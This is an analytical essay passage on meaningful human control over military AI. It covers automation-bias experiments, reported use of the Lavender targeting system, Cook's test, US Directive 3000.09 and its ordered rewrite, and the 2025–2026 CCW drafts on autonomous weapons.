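Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they saw ten aircraft, partly or heavily obscured, for ten or seven seconds each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an algorithm, whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

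Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points. People who had failed every practice round switched on an algorithm's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

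These rates include people who rightly corrected a mistake, so they do not measure automation bias directly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, counted switches to a wrong answer separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent.

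Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. The adjusted estimates for rounds with wrong advice are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, which better indicate how often people follow bad advice. The cadets also responded sensibly to information about testing, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Training may explain the difference between cadets and the public, but the study cannot establish this because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public.

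A survey can show who defers to a machine and which descriptions of it lead them to defer, but it cannot reproduce fear, fatigue, hours of uneventful watching or the risk that a wrong answer will kill someone. Participants had a protection that operators may lack, because they made their own identification before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who reviews a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. The experiment also could not detect cases in which people fail to act because a machine gives no warning.

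Trusting a system too little can be as deadly as trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. An assessor should therefore check whether operators can tell the system's good advice from bad, and should not treat a high rate of rejection as proof of control.

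### AI-proposed targets in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that helps analysts identify suspected combatants. It is not an autonomous weapon system, because humans decide whether to attack the people it flags. Its use still raises the question of whether their approval amounts to control.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the military relied heavily on AI-generated target lists and had cut verification time, with officers approving recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israel Defense Forces replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, that its systems aided human analysis without replacing it, and that the published figures were "baseless in fact". A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes both accounts. Kahn and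 colleagues think the twenty-second figure was probably wrong. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

Because of this disagreement, an assessor needs to know both how long officers took to approve attacks and how much uncertainty commanders accepted. If officers had only twenty seconds, they made a conscious decision but hardly an informed one, like the person who presses a button when a light goes on. If they had enough time but commanders accepted too much uncertainty, the poor decision was made in the rules of engagement, and an assessor would not find it by observing the officers.

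The pressure on approval times has continued. Kahn and colleagues write that in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to give commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

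### Cook's test

Cook proposes a more measurable test of meaningful human control, for use by the lawyers and officials who review new weapons. It has three factors:

- Time: how long after humans lose the ability to abort or divert the weapon it could still strike.
- Geography: how large an area it could strike in, and what kind of area.
- Discernment: how well it distinguishes its targets and takes account of the circumstances before it attacks.

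Cook weighs the factors together, so a weapon that does badly on one must do well on the others to pass. An anti-personnel landmine does very badly on time, because it may explode decades later, and on discernment, because it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. It would usually fail unless its users kept it away from civilians and removed it in time. The AIM-120 passes easily because it flies for a few minutes, has a range of about 100 kilometres and has a designated target. A planned American vessel that could hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact falls in between. Its users could improve its score by making it check in regularly, reducing its patrol area or narrowing its target criteria.

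Time and area are easier to measure than "sufficient information", and they restore limits that are only implicit in the primer's third component. They would immediately reveal the problem with the Harpy. But Cook gives no thresholds or weights for them, and concedes that states would exploit the ambiguity.

The test also doesn't assess the people operating the weapon. A Patriot battery with a supervisor able to stop it would do well on time and reasonably well on geography, even if its crew did not understand the system. A target list like Lavender's would hardly register, because a human approves each strike. Cook's factors are therefore most useful for judging how long an operator's information will remain valid, but they cannot replace questions about what the operator knows and how the crew has trained.

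### Signs that a component is not met

An assessor can look for most failures in logs, exercises and test records. People are probably not making informed, conscious decisions if:

- they approve targets faster than anyone could examine the evidence;
- they accept deliberately planted errors in exercises;
- nobody can name the person who activated an automatic mode, or explain why it stayed on after the threat changed.

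They probably lack sufficient information to ensure lawfulness if:

- they cannot justify a target without citing the machine's recommendation;
- nobody can say which civilian or friendly objects the weapon might mistake for a target;
- the weapon can keep attacking after the information behind its launch has gone out of date.

Testing and training are probably inadequate if:

- the tests left out conditions that the weapon will meet in use, such as friendly aircraft in a crowded sky;
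- operators cannot describe how the system fails, or have not recently practised without automation;
- developers changed the software or the AI model after testing, and nobody repeated the tests or retrained the crews.

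## Writing human control into policy and treaty text

Anyone who writes a human role into a policy or treaty has to choose between "judgment", which the Pentagon has used since 2012, and "control", which campaigners for a treaty want.

A person exercises judgment, usually before the weapon fires. A commander who studies the target, the weapon and the surroundings and then launches a missile has exercised judgment, even if nobody can call the missile back. Control also covers what the weapon does afterwards, including whether anyone could have limited or stopped it. The word "judgment" therefore favors a government with many fire-and-forget missiles, which already comply, while campaigners benefit from "control" because they can check for specific features, such as a time limit or an off switch.

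The word "control" or "judgment" alone may not cover every case. A person who presses a button whenever a light goes on controls whether the weapon fires but exercises no judgment. A commander may judge carefully and then release a weapon that attacks the wrong target. The primer's first two components describe judgment and the third requires effective control, so together they cover both cases.

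### The American standard

The American rule is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Neither paragraph specifies how much judgment is appropriate, so Horowitz and Scharre's complaint that "meaningful" was undefined also applies to "appropriate".

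The more detailed rules resemble the primer's third component. They keep the 2012 safeguards on testing, training and doctrine. The interface has to make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or break off or request further input. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a six-hour search over a large area complies with it.

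The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they engage only objects, but the requirement of appropriate human judgment still applies. The Pentagon thus applies one flexible standard to every weapon but reviews some more closely than others, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a strict standard with a list of exceptions.

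Horowitz led the 2023 revision and told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. The revision created a working group to gather the information that senior reviewers need, but Horowitz explained to Breaking Defense (2023) that the approval requirements stayed the same.

The revision did not end the confusion about what the directive requires. Horowitz complained in 2025 that many people inside the Pentagon had thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, although it does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. It also does not require a human "in the loop", a phrase the drafters left out on purpose. Yet in June 2026 a defence official cited the directive to support the view that a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official and Horowitz can both be right only if the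 loop includes the commander's decision to use force at all. Horowitz would drop the phrase because it wrongly implies that someone watches the weapon continuously.

### The objection to "meaningful human control"

According to Horowitz, the US government has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" because the phrase implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons do not meet, "let alone unguided weapons". Horowitz and Scharre made the same argument in the primer, but only against the robot arms control committee's definition. They then offered a definition that existing weapons could satisfy.

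The argument is a valid objection to the phrase itself only if meaningful control has to mean close supervision. The primer's three components don't require close supervision, because a pilot can have meaningful control over a missile that nobody can recall. The government still has a reason for caution, because the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots equates the phrase with a ban, and a state that accepts the phrase cannot be sure that others will read it as the primer does.

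Some American allies are less wary of the term. The Cove article on command responsibility quotes a British framework that promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", although the rule for British forces refers to "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles refer to "judgment and care".

Horowitz and Scharre also distinguish controlling the use of force from controlling an individual weapon. A commander can satisfy a rule about the use of force by approving a mission, but a rule about each weapon requires a decision much closer to the strike.

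In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, an October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn divide military decisions into three stages. Leaders first decide to start an operation, then commanders and their staffs choose targets, and finally operators use particular weapons against them. Software that recommends targets belongs to the second stage and is not a weapon system. A standard for autonomous weapons therefore does not cover it, even if it has more influence than the weapon on who dies.

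Horowitz and Kahn also describe autonomy as a spectrum, and would ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets instead of whether it is autonomous. A spectrum describes the technology better, but a drafter still needs a threshold, because officials have to know which weapons need a review. Disagreement over terms also causes practical problems. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the 2026 rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic partly to the company using the term "fully autonomous weapons" while the Pentagon used "autonomous weapon systems".

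Senators have tried to extend the American standard to the second stage. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that the Senate's defence authorisation bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though the bill did not specify what that judgment would involve. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans have a central role in decisions to use force.

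### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to issue it and required a review every year after that. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before this, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) points out.

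The memorandum requires the update to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command. Commanders remain accountable, and AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum does not mention human judgment, but it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Under a literal reading, an AI-guided missile that nobody can redirect after launch would fail this standard, even though the government objects to "meaningful human control" because existing weapons would not meet it.

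Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary a week later. He was worried about any revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment, and asked how the department would reduce those risks.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was no public report of a new version, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, so anyone who cites the directive should give the version's date. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still urging the department to update its definitions.

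### The treaty draft and the three components

From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva was tasked with formulating, by consensus, elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", so the result could become a treaty or something weaker. Its drafts tried to reconcile the terms "judgement" and "control" with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

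The full clause appears in the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Under it, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law, and states "should" ensure this judgement and control through a list of measures. "Should" is weaker than the "shall" of a legal duty, so even a treaty with this wording would leave states some freedom over the measures.

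Reaching Critical Will recorded that the phrase had moved from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Governments from either of the primer's two schools could accept the clause. Its new position suggests an additional requirement, as the maximalists want, but its wording still treats human control as a means of complying with existing law, as the first school does.

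By July 2026 the clause had become paragraph 36 of the group's draft report, with the measures in four subparagraphs. The table compares the December and July drafts with the primer.

| Subject | The primer | The CCW drafts of December 2025 and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Informed and conscious | A human assesses legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command |
| Information | Enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure lawfulness | Users must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects |
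| Testing and training | Part of meaningful human control | In separate paragraphs on the weapon's life cycle |
| Time, area and number of attacks | Implicit at most | Limits stated explicitly |
| Changes to the mission | Not in the components | The weapon cannot make significant changes without a human |
| Stopping the weapon | No general requirement | Deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction |

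The December draft matches the first component least closely. It requires a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, but not to make a conscious decision before each attack. It limits the number of engagements, which implies that a weapon may carry out several by itself. The commander of the bomber-hunting aircraft could comply by authorising four attacks in advance.

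The draft may be stricter about information than it looks, because it prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. For a Harpy, this requirement covers the whole search. The primer's second component is as strict only if the assessor treats the search as a single action.

The December draft matches the primer most closely on testing and training. It requires realistic tests, training for operators and their commanders, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July version of the testing rules as essential to making human control meaningful. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, not ICRAC, the robot arms control committee.) The primer also treats testing as essential to meaningful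 control, although the drafters put testing and control in separate paragraphs.

The December text goes further than the primer on stopping a weapon, but not as far as ICRAC. It lists timely deactivation as one option and a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism as another. A missile that destroys itself after missing would comply, even if nobody could recall it. So would a loitering weapon that destroys itself after nine hours, because the clause does not require that anyone be able to intervene before then. The limits on duration and area have to address that risk.

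The ICRC endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second was to restrict targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying troops is a military objective only while they use it, and a weapon that selects it may strike after it has returned to civilian service. The December draft had included a related restriction to "military objects" within a defined perimeter, but the July draft did not. The three components include neither addition.

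The December draft also has an accountability section requiring states to ensure that individuals are accountable and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This section is more explicit than the primer but does not solve Crootof's case, because it does not identify who is at fault when everyone has acted properly.

### Influence and resemblance

The primer's clearest connection with American policy is through its authors. Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz led its 2023 revision. But the primer took much of the content the two documents share from the directive, including the safeguards behind its third component. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, for example, closely follows the 2012 text. Horowitz's role in 2023 shows continuity between the primer and the directive, but it doesn't show that the primer changed the policy.

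CCW delegates had access to the three components, because CNAS included them in its 2015 guide and presented them to the meeting. The clause drafted a decade later resembles the primer, but there is no documented evidence that the primer influenced it. The December 2025 text cites no literature, and its drafters could have found the same ideas about testing and training in the American directive. The limits on time and area are evidence against the primer as the main source, since Horowitz and Scharre left them out of their wording and Article 36 had emphasised them.

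### The September text and the Review Conference

There was agreement on elements but not on a treaty. Reuters reported in March 2026, in an article carried by ThePrint, that Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed new legally binding instruments and considered existing law sufficient. The expert group's last meeting under its mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September.

On the second day, just after the chair had proposed revisions to the draft, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement by Bonnie Docherty, urged states to adopt the text in its current form or a stronger one. She wanted to keep the measures in paragraph 36 and strongly recommended linking the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The document list kept by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office,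 includes a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before the group adopted its report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced an agreement among 128 countries.

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result the following week to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference. In the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he refers to "control and human judgment". Türkiye used the same words for the final report in another United Nations transcript. In this order, "human" clearly describes only the judgment, so a government could argue that software may provide the control as long as people exercise judgment. Docherty's recommendation would have prevented that reading.

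Türkiye also put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Russia told the United Nations meeting that human control was important for complying with the law, but that states should decide what forms it takes. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs after a few delegations demanded last-minute changes. These governments had all accepted the report a week earlier.

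The group recommended that the Review Conference, due in November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus on the form of future work. It did not recommend negotiations on a treaty. Austria wanted the conference to authorise them and said that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing, while Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The recommendation did not settle what legal force the elements would have, and any party could still block a mandate to turn the elements into a protocol.
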